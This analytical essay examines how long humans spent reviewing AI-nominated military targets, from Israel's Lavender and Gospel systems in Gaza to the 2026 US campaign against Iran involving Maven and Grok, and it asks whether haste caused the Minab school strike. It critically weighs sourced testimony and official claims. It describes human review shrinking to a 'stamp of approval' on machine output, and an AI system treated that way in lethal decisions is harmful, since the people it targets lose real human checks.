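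The essay also describes Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the air operations centre in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some of the shifts and spent longer than their American counterparts reconsidering risks before approving a strike. Fyfe found no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage on those shifts. The British also worked under tighter rules of engagement, so the extra time may explain only part of the result.

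The formula leaves out valid targets that reviewers wrongly reject, and it counts every wrong approval equally, whether the object is an empty shed or a clinic.

### Why strike totals do not reveal review time

Dividing the hours in a campaign by the number of targets a force says it struck gives the average time between targets. It doesn't give the time spent on each decision, which also depends on how many people reviewed targets and how many nominations they saw. Outsiders seldom know either number. The Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. That is one every 86 seconds on average. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) cites an American claim of more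 than 2,000 targets in four days, or one every 173 seconds.

Neither interval measures the time spent on each decision. The strikes were not evenly spaced, since more than 100 aircraft launched in a single wave, alongside salvos of missiles. Caine said the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning", and that the salvos hit hundreds of preplanned targets. Even for routine daily air sorties, CSET gives 72 hours as the long-standing timeline for deliberate planning.

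Dividing the length of an attack by the number of strikes can badly misstate the time spent on each decision, as an earlier attack on Iran shows. In June 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs on two nuclear sites in roughly 25 minutes, or one every 107 seconds. In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* (2026), Burak Oktenli explains that planners had chosen the targets, the weapon and the number of bombs over the preceding years. Oktenli argues that the 2026 campaign's compressed targeting cycle, by contrast, removed the time when someone would have checked old data. That may be true of some targets, but the strike total can't establish it, since many of the first day's targets were also preplanned.

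The time available for each target depends as much on the number of reviewers as on preparation. If a force has 1,000 targets to review, twenty people working eight hours a day for 60 days before the war have 9.6 hours for each. If the force leaves all the reviews to the first day of the war and keeps twenty reviewers on duty throughout, they have 29 minutes for each target. One officer who signs every approval during those 24 hours has 86 seconds for each.

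Totals also exclude the nominations that people dismissed. A force that struck 1,000 targets might have considered 1,100 or 20,000, and the easy dismissals may have taken seconds. The interval also depends on what the force chooses to count. Airwars notes that one target may receive several strikes and one strike may use several munitions, with no standard ratio between them. Israel said it had dropped more than 5,000 bombs on Iran by the fifth day of the war, while Airwars put the number of Israeli targets at around 2,000 in the first four days. Over 96 hours, those counts work out to one bomb every 69 seconds or one target every 173 seconds.

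A slower rate of strikes does not prove that reviews are longer. Israel said it struck 11,000 targets in the first 23 days of its war in Gaza, an average of one every three minutes. Vision of Humanity quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who reviewed people marked as targets there and described spending 20 seconds on each.

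## How long did Israeli reviewers spend on each target in Gaza?

The 20-second figure comes from one Israeli intelligence officer, identified as "B.", who was describing how he checked people whom a program called Lavender had marked as suspected militants. He was one of six intelligence officers interviewed for Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call released in April 2024. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Later reporting put the vetting of a target at anywhere from three minutes to five hours, so no single figure covers the whole campaign.

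### How Lavender marked 37,000 people

Lavender nominates people as targets. According to Abraham's sources, it used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to score almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Developers trained the program on data about known members, and it looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. Three people familiar with the systems confirmed the scoring to The Washington Post for a December 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald republished. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise a person's score.

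Four of the officers Abraham interviewed said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B. called this the peak and said the number "changed all the time", depending on the score the army set as the threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. The 37,000 is therefore the number of people Lavender nominated at one setting, and the number whom reviewers approved or the army attacked could be very different.

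Some of the errors may have come from the training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers. That would make the program more likely to mark other civilians whose communications resembled theirs.

### From a sample check to a general permission

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and the list had a few dozen names. For each one, staff cross-checked the evidence of his rank and found out where he lived and when he was at home. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, whatever his rank. It concluded that staff could not do these checks for tens of thousands of people.

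Lavender was an auxiliary tool at first. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found it was right 90 per cent of the time. The army then gave general permission to adopt its lists. Officers no longer had to check why the program had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. They said the army in effect asked them to treat a marking as an order.

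Checking a sample is a sound way to estimate a program's error rate. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error would be between three and four percentage points. But the estimate can't show which people were wrongly marked. At an error rate of ten per cent, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would be errors, and only an examination of individual cases could have found them. The estimate also holds only for the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and a larger share of the markings at that threshold would presumably be wrong.

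Abraham writes in one passage that the sample measured whether Lavender had correctly identified someone's affiliation with Hamas, and in another that it measured whether the person belonged to the military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so identifying a police officer might count as a success by the first standard and an error by the second.

### What the 20 seconds covered

Under the general permission, the sources said, reviewers checked only that a suspected junior militant was male before the army bombed his house. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

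This 20-second check was all that remained of what targeting doctrine calls validation. B. said that permission to bomb was still subject to an examination of collateral damage, so the 20 seconds do not include any time spent assessing the danger to civilians.

Listening for a male voice could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman in error, but not that it had marked the wrong man. According to B., most of the program's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. In those cases, a reviewer who heard a male voice would have approved the wrong person as a target.

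B.'s workload doesn't explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each target. Even with fifty targets in an eight-hour shift, he would have had almost ten minutes for each, although he presumably had other duties. The officers mostly explained it as a matter of priorities. One who defended the practice said it was worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander, but not a junior militant. For junior targets, he was willing to accept the program's margin of error and the risk of attacking someone by mistake. B. also trusted the program. He and his colleagues made fuller checks at first but stopped when it seemed to be right most of the time. He said he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

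### Pressure for targets and limits on civilian deaths

The officers described constant demands for more names. B. recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets". Another officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. One such system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person came home. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, found similar pressure. The air force had run through much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days, and five officers said that the military encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of new ones each day.

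Two of Abraham's sources said the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. They said nobody weighed the value of the individual target against the expected harm. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. The sources also said the army several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill a senior commander.

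Kingsley found the order behind the higher of the two figures for junior militants. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier conflicts the limit had sometimes been five and only rarely ten or more. On 5 November the leadership began requiring special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry.

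A fixed limit allows a quick decision because an officer only has to compare it with an estimate. Officers typically made that estimate quickly too, by taking a building's prewar number of residents and assuming that they had fled at the same rate as the rest of the neighbourhood, which the military judged from phone use. Tracing the phones of the building's other known residents was a better method, but it could take more than an hour, and Kingsley reports that officers often lacked the time for this when targets were low-ranking.

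The model's estimate of how many people were in a building could be far off. In November 2023 the military bombed a house in Gaza City, saying it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war. The neighbourhood was largely empty by the time of the strike, so the model's estimate would have been only a handful of people. Two survivors told the Times that 52 people were inside and that at least 42 died.

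Although these reviews were short, eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. One of Abraham's sources described a man whom the staff had located at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside. Ten more minutes of checking would hardly have delayed that attack, and checking again shortly before the strike might have prevented it.

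### The Gospel and Kochavi's hundred targets a day

A separate system called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other sites as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described it in November 2023, drawing on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. A former officer said a person would check the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Someone who had worked in the army's targeting division said the staff followed a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt judged on how many targets they produced. The 20-second figure is for people marked by Lavender, and nobody has reported an equivalent for the Gospel's buildings.

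The NZ Herald article describes a fuller procedure, in which the Gospel's algorithms search satellite images, intercepted communications and other data for targets such as tunnels and rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, the military's store of approved targets. A former military leader said the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. He was talking about finding signs of digging or buried rockets in years of imagery, so his figure measures data processing and doesn't show how long the human review took afterwards.

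The best-known figure for Israeli targeting speed predates the war. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, gave it in an interview with the news site Ynet on 30 June 2023, according to The Jewish Press (2024). He said the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that "this machine" generated 100 new ones every day during an 11-day operation there in 2021. That is 730 times the earlier rate. He seems to have used "this machine" to mean the whole targeting division, not just its software, and he described the division as hundreds of officers and soldiers working with AI.

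The figure of 50 a year can't include every target the army used to find. +972 Magazine notes that Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 51 days in 2014. At 50 a year, the army would have needed more than a century to identify that many. Kochavi may have been referring to one kind of target, or to a slow period between wars. His comparison covers how many targets the division produced, and he did not say how long anyone spent examining each one.

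### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military disputes much of this account. In its reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. IDF directives require analysts to independently verify that a target meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions the directives set.

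The procedures also require assessing the military advantage and expected collateral damage for each target individually, and the IDF denied making these assessments by category. It said it does not strike when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Commanders must judge this on the information available before the strike, not on its results. The IDF added that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, and that Hamas hides its fighters and weapons among civilians. It rejected outright the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

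Later in 2024 the military told Kingsley that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied solely on Lavender. It acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its methods remained lawful.

The IDF's denial that it predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The speaker, who headed the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, the IDF's signals-intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to Abraham. He also stressed that people make the decisions. He did not name Lavender in the passages Abraham quotes, but he described the same method as Abraham's sources.

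The description of Lavender as a database is better supported, since sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that it was one of several databases listing the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. A database can hold a score next to each name, so the two descriptions may refer to the same thing.

### Can both accounts be true?

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), an analysis for the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the IDF's and the officers' accounts can largely be reconciled. In Elliott's reading, the IDF describes the tools' purpose and how the targeting process is supposed to work, while the officers describe how people used the tools in the first weeks of the war. Elliott also notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. Some units could skip an independent examination that a directive requires, or treat listening to a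 voice as enough.

The accounts conflict on whether further review followed. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say Lavender and the Gospel are used at a "very preliminary" stage. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers later examine the recommendations in a target room, and Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send targets back. If that happened to every person Lavender marked, B.'s 20 seconds would be the first of several reviews. Abraham's sources, however, say there was no later identity check for junior militants.

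Elliott finds it implausible that Israel had enough military lawyers to keep up a diligent review. Israel announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran put the number of military lawyers assigned to the Gaza front at no more than about 50, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. Ten lawyers working in parallel at that rate would have about 17 minutes for each target, which is short for a difficult case but fifty times as long as B.'s check. Staff had also already studied many of the early targets, which came from the pre-war bank. The first 100 hours ended more than a week before the army gave its general permission to use Lavender's lists, so the calculation has little bearing on how officers reviewed those lists.

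Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied below the article that armies don't need a lawyer to review every target, because commanders learn to apply the law themselves. Cox also objected to basing such a serious accusation on anonymous testimony. Elliott answered that Israel itself cites legal review as evidence that its strikes are lawful. Five people told the Post that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each target before it entered the bank, so the Israeli military seems to have considered a lawyer's review necessary for those targets.

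It is unclear how long the army kept using the shortest reviews, because the officers' dates conflict. The general permission came about two weeks into the war. But an officer Abraham calls E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another source said the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked only a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. On E.'s dates, the permission came just as the bombing it was meant to speed up was ending. Sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets for attacks on homes.

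At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of verification also varied between units. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough.

The NZ Herald article reports similar variation in how much reviewers checked targets. According to two people, at the start of the war the military cut the human-derived intelligence needed to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A person familiar with the work thought this acceptable in wartime, but said, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

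The same article says vetting took between three minutes and five hours, and that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's "target factory". If each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 hours of labour a day. Israel said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, which would allow more than five hours of staff time for each. The real figure was probably lower, since the soldiers also handled nominations that never led to a strike. Still, the overall rate of strikes didn't require decisions in 20 seconds.

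The 20-second figure is best read as the time one officer spent on one check of suspected junior militants, during a period when his unit had dropped the fuller examination.

### Which claims have independent support?

The Guardian also published the story in April 2024, but its coverage is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The New York Times and the Washington Post did their own interviews.

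| Claim | Basis in Abraham's report | Times and Post investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds for each person | One officer, B. | Neither gives this figure |
| Only check was that the target was male | B. and other sources | One person told the Post this was so "at certain times" |
| A Lavender listing was enough | Several sources | Three officers told the Times this was so in some units |
| 90 per cent accuracy in a sample | Sources, number not given | Neither reports the sample |
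| 37,000 people marked | Four officers | Neither gives a count |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Two officers | The Times verified an order setting the limit at 20 |
| Pressure to produce targets | B. and another source | Five officers told the Times of daily numbers |

The limit of 20 civilians has the strongest support, because the Times checked the military's orders with officers who knew their content. The 20-second figure has the weakest support. Some of the anonymous officers may have spoken to more than one outlet, which matters most for claims with only two or three sources. But this overlap can't explain all of the agreement, since Kingsley's team interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials.

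Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools, including Lavender and the Gospel, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on a faulty record would not necessarily do better than one who spent 20 seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that the evidence pointed to an emphasis on speed over accuracy, but that outsiders could not fully judge the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

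*The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) describes a language model similar to ChatGPT that Unit 8200 developed for surveillance and trained on intercepted Arabic conversations between Palestinians. Such a model could help an analyst search the evidence on a suspect or produce more suspects to examine, so we can't infer from its existence how long anyone spends on each suspect.

*What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (GZERO Media, 2026) reports what American officials who had studied Israel's methods told Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote *Project Maven*. The officials thought Israel had stayed within the law of war, but they saw it "leaning in towards autonomous processes" and contrasted this with American practice. Manson's account also draws on +972's reporting, so it is only partly independent. GZERO's summary refers to very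 little time between AI-surfaced intelligence and strikes. That interval is kill-chain time, and some officers recalled gaps of several hours.

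## What is known about pace and human review in the 2026 strikes on Iran?

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began at 1:15 a.m. on 28 February 2026. Most of the public figures on the campaign come from fact sheets and senior officials, whereas information about the reviews in Gaza comes largely from officers who did the work. The Iran figures show the pace of the strikes fairly well, but they don't include how long a person spent approving each target.

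### Counting the targets

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, published a running count of "targets struck". Its first figure was "over 1,000" in 24 hours, according to IANS's *US blitz hits 1,000 Iran military sites*. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) also took its figure from military fact sheets and statements, so it doesn't independently confirm the count. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported totals of 900 after the first day, 1,200 after 48 hours and 1,700 after 72. Israel National News reported that just under 100 hours into the war, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions.

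Three later CENTCOM fact sheets update the count. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day. The last column of the table shows the average daily pace since the previous count.

| Time since the start | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
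|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | 1,200 | 200 |
| 72 hours | 1,700 | 500 |
| 4 days | about 2,000 | 300 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 440 |
| 29 days | over 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 days | over 13,000 | 220 |

CENTCOM rounded its totals, so the averages are approximate. The last one could be anywhere from about 110 to 330.

The often-quoted pace of 300 to 500 targets a day is an estimate from the think tank CSIS, not a Pentagon figure. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* described it as a sustainable pace that the campaign had settled into. The estimate fits CENTCOM's counts up to late March. Army Recognition's *U.S. sustains 500 daily air strikes on Iran* (2026) changed CSIS's "targets" to "strikes" and put the top of the range in its headline.

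The same substitution of strikes for targets turns the 38-day total into "13,000 strikes". CENTCOM and the White House, which Klare cites for the total, both counted targets. CENTCOM also reported more than 11,000 combat flights by 28 March, which makes it easy to confuse flights with targets. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so the thousand targets on the first day were about three times the average.

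The Debrief quotes a much higher figure from an analysis by Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett for the Lieber Institute at West Point. The analysis states that CENTCOM claimed to be "generating 1,000 targets per hour". At that rate, software would have proposed as many targets in 13 hours as American forces struck in 38 days. The 6 April fact sheet does not contain the figure. It is the same number as the XVIII Airborne Corps' goal for decisions, so someone may have confused the two. Even if CENTCOM did make the claim, the figure would measure how many targets were nominated, not how many of them people approved.

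### The war after 6 April

The total of 13,000 leaves out strikes later in the year. The United States and Iran signed a 60-day ceasefire on 17 June, but it held for little more than a week, according to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026). Sampson (2026) reported in *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites* that American forces struck such sites in Iran on 26 June. In late July, CENTCOM announced a twelfth consecutive night of strikes, according to Israel National News' *CENTCOM announces twelfth consecutive nights of strikes in Iran* (2026).

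The war was still continuing in late November. The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) describes Iran's claims that it shot down American drones and that tankers hit mines in the Strait of Hormuz. It also cites a New York Times report that President Donald Trump was considering a new round of extensive strikes. Trump said only that "we'll see what happens after January 1". The figures for the first 38 days may therefore be a poor guide to how American forces chose and reviewed targets in the summer, or would do so in a new campaign.

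### How much of the target list existed before the war?

At least part of the opening target list was prepared well before the strikes. General Caine described months and sometimes years of planning "against this particular target set", according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, so he was referring to planning for the targets as well as the aircraft and supplies. Army Recognition also reports that the first day's strikes drew on lists CENTCOM had prepared in advance. Within days, staff had to identify and verify new targets and fit them into the schedule.

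Other reporting gives the software a larger role in choosing targets. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post account in which Maven suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Post also said the system turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations". This is compatible with Caine's remark, because planners could have used Maven during the months of preparation and again once the war began. A preplanned target could therefore also be AI-generated, and one that the software suggested in January could have had weeks of human study before a missile hit it.

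The preparation also makes it hard to isolate Maven's effect on the first-day total. CSIS calls a thousand targets in 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no count for the earlier period. With a list ready in advance, a force can strike as many targets on the first day as its aircraft and missiles allow, so the total partly reflects how many weapons the United States had assembled around Iran.

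Staff can study fixed targets, such as factories, for years. The White House counted 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. It also counted about 1,500 air defence targets and more than 2,000 command and control targets, and both of these categories can include mobile equipment. The three categories make up about 5,000 of the 13,000 targets, and the breakdown doesn't separate old targets from new ones.

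The campaign needed new targets as it went on. On 11 March, when American forces had struck about 5,500 targets, Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". They struck at least 7,000 more over the next four weeks. CENTCOM does not explain in its fact sheet whether it counts a site twice if aircraft hit it twice, so some of those may have been repeat strikes.

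By the end of March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced 200 "dynamic strikes" in a single night, in which aircraft already in flight received new targets, according to NTD's *US Warplanes Struck 200 Short-Notice Targets in Iran, Hegseth Says* (2026). The fact sheets imply an average of a little over 200 targets a day at about that time. If that night was typical, most targets were by then short-notice ones, but Hegseth may have announced the figure because it was unusually high.

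Neither Caine's remark nor Army Recognition's description includes the share of targets that planners had prepared before the war. That share affects how much time was available for review. Planners could have studied a first-day target for months, though the strike that day on a school in Minab suggests that a long time on a list does not guarantee a recent check. If staff found a target while the aircraft was in the air, they had to complete every step from detection to approval in the hours before it turned for home.

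### What took "seconds"?

Cooper gave the best-known official account of AI's role in a video on 11 March. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI tools help his command "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" and can turn "processes" that once took hours, or even days, "into seconds". He promised that people would always make the final decision on whether and when to shoot at a target. He didn't name any of the systems.

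The three sentences describe fast data processing followed by a human decision of unstated length. Cooper applied "seconds" to sifting data and said separately that people make the decision to shoot. His statements would be true whether an analyst who got the relevant images and intercepts in five seconds then studied them for ten seconds or for half an hour.

However, his last sentence could suggest more, because it doesn't specify which "processes" he means. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported the remark right after describing the kill chain as the process of "designating, identifying and striking targets". A reader could easily conclude that the whole chain, including a person's approval, now takes seconds.

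In written testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven and a second system, the War Data Platform, with enabling US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said the two systems had cut "targeting timelines from days into seconds". Taken literally, a targeting timeline includes approval, so this would mean that approval also took only seconds.

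The "seconds" figure can't be literally true of the whole kill chain, because a cruise missile alone takes many minutes to fly from a ship to a target inland. On the next page of his testimony, Stanley said that the time needed to synchronise targeting across CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not define "synchronise", but it presumably means coordinating which units will strike which targets, and when. If that still takes hours, the "seconds" must refer to some smaller step, such as finding an object in an image or matching a target with an available aircraft, though his testimony doesn't say which.

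In *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026), Gregory Allen, who once directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI centre, compared newer software with what was available in 2019. He said a model could then detect 20 people in a photograph, while a language model can add that none of them were there yesterday, that there are certain weapons near them, and that certain aircraft are within range. Allen said it can "almost write the first draft" of an intelligence report, which an analyst then reviews.

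That draft saves time, but it also means the analyst no longer has to look at the evidence in order to write the report. The analyst can read the conclusion in seconds and has to make a deliberate effort to go back to the images. Faster drafting could therefore leave more time to examine a target or make it easier to skip the examination, and neither Cooper nor Stanley said which happened in Iran.

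### The sworn statement about Grok

The most specific official claim about AI in the campaign came from a lawsuit about air pollution. In April 2026, the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that the gas turbines powering its data centres lacked permits the Clean Air Act requires. In June, the government asked the court to dismiss the case. It attached a sworn declaration by Stanley to its filing, the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026).

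Stanley wanted to show that the military needs Grok, xAI's language model. He wrote that Grok was one of only four proprietary models able to support national security work, and one of three suitable for the Pentagon's Secret and Top Secret networks. As an example of Grok's usefulness, he wrote that American forces had sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" during Epic Fury.

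The U.S. Department of Justice summarized Stanley's sentence as saying that Grok, working through Maven, "enabled" the strikes. The Debrief quotes more of the sentence, in which Stanley says "MSS frontier workflows" enabled them (MSS is the Maven Smart System). He then called the result a testament to the efficiency that the government version of Grok had made possible. Here he credits Grok with helping the system work well, but he doesn't claim that it chose the 2,000 targets, let alone that it "fired" the missiles, as The Debrief put it.

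Stanley's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours is close to Cooper's total for the entire American campaign in just under 100 hours. In effect, Stanley was crediting Maven with a part in practically every American strike of those four days, including strikes on targets that planners had prepared long before. "Enabled" may therefore mean only that information about a target passed through the system at some point. Stanley didn't compare the figure with results from a period or unit that worked without Grok, so readers can't tell from it how much time the model saved.

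Earlier reports, including the Washington Post's, named Anthropic's Claude as the language model in Maven during the opening strikes. CSIS wrote that Claude had supplied Maven's language-model functions "to date", and that it was unclear which other companies' models would be added. But the government had ended its contracts with Anthropic at the end of February, just as the war began, after the company refused to allow its technology to be used for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. Pakistan Today's *US says Musk's Grok AI was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reports that the switch to other models was not immediate.

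Both models may have been running in those first four days, perhaps for different tasks. Or Stanley may have used Maven's early results to illustrate the value of a model that was used mostly later. The government had an obvious reason to stress Grok's importance in this case. But Stanley was writing under oath, and so is more likely to have described Grok's role generously than to have invented it.

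Common Dreams pointed out that the declaration identified none of the 2,000 targets. The passages that the Justice Department and The Debrief quoted don't explain which steps Grok performed, how many of the targets were on a list before the war, or who reviewed the model's output and for how long. The figure was still in use in November, but for attacks rather than targets. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations accused the United States of using AI to plan and carry out some 2,000 attacks in four days, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*.

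### Who approved the strikes, and how long did they take?

American officials have repeatedly said that a person decides. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reported that Cooper said at a briefing on 16 April, "Humans are always in the loop in this process." That is weaker than his March promise about final decisions, because a person can be "in the loop" by checking labels on images. Trump told Time magazine that he wouldn't let AI make lethal decisions and called this "a decision that a president has to make", though he cannot have meant that he personally examined each of 13,000 targets.

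Neither man said who did examine them. Under US targeting doctrine, the joint force commander approves the list of targets. In this campaign, that would have been Cooper, unless he delegated the authority. Someone more junior at an operations centre presumably approved new targets for aircraft already in flight. Stanley testified that Maven had more than 50,000 users and gave everyone from the operator at the front to the president the same view. Neither fact shows who could approve a strike or how many users reviewed targets.

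On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth asking what part AI had played in choosing targets, assessing intelligence and "making legal determinations". According to Lee, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Hegseth at a Senate hearing on 30 April that she had not yet heard him rule out letting AI make "final targeting determinations". Cooper had publicly promised seven weeks earlier that AI would not make them, but his promise was about his own campaign and doesn't bind the rest of the Pentagon.

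CENTCOM's April fact sheet, Cooper's reported statements and Stanley's testimony don't include the time spent on each approval, and neither do the accounts by CSIS and Klare, who wrote at length about Maven's part in the war. This evidence therefore doesn't support claims that American officers approved Iranian targets in seconds, or assurances that they examined each one carefully. At the campaign's average rate, twenty reviewers on duty around the clock would have had more than an hour for each target, so the pace of strikes did not by itself force anyone to hurry. But nobody outside the military knows how many reviewers there were, or how many nominations they rejected.

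The same gap exists for Israel, which may have struck more targets than the United States in the first two weeks. On 13 March, Hegseth said that the two air forces had together struck more than 15,000 targets, or "well over 1,000 a day", according to AFP's *US, Israel hit more than 15,000 targets in Iran war* (2026). CENTCOM's count at the time was about 6,000, which leaves some 9,000 for Israel, or more than 600 a day. The two forces may define a target differently, so the subtraction is rough. Airwars had more cautiously estimated 500 Israeli targets a day for the first four days, assuming that Israel kept up the rate it announced for the first day.

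The 20-second review from Gaza can't be assumed to apply to those 9,000 targets, because that officer was listening to recordings to check that a suspected militant was male. Israel's published totals for Iran include hundreds of air defence systems and command sites, and an officer would need to look at recent images to check one of those.

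## Did haste cause the strike on the school in Minab?

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, during classes on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign. The US military's target database still listed the building as part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. That mistake was years old, so the pace of the war did not cause it, but a slower process might have caught it. Any answer is provisional because the Pentagon has not released its investigation and the fullest accounts come from unnamed officials.

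### What the missiles hit

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the school fewer than 100 yards from the base. The school stood inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. NPR also reviewed satellite images and concluded that the school was probably one of several buildings hit in a precision strike on the base (Michigan Public, *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported*, 2026).

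A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that two cruise missiles had hit the school. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base. This finding is consistent with a database error, since an accurate missile will hit the wrong building if planners give it that building's coordinates.

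Sources give different death tolls. On the day of the strike, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount, the Associated Press (AP) reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children.

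Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but news organisations disagree on whom that figure covers. AP treats it as the total, whereas CNN reported 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. Iranian officials have also spoken of more than 175 dead (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The best-supported total is 156 or 157, because the prosecutor's final count and the UN mission's differ by only one.

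### Evidence of American responsibility

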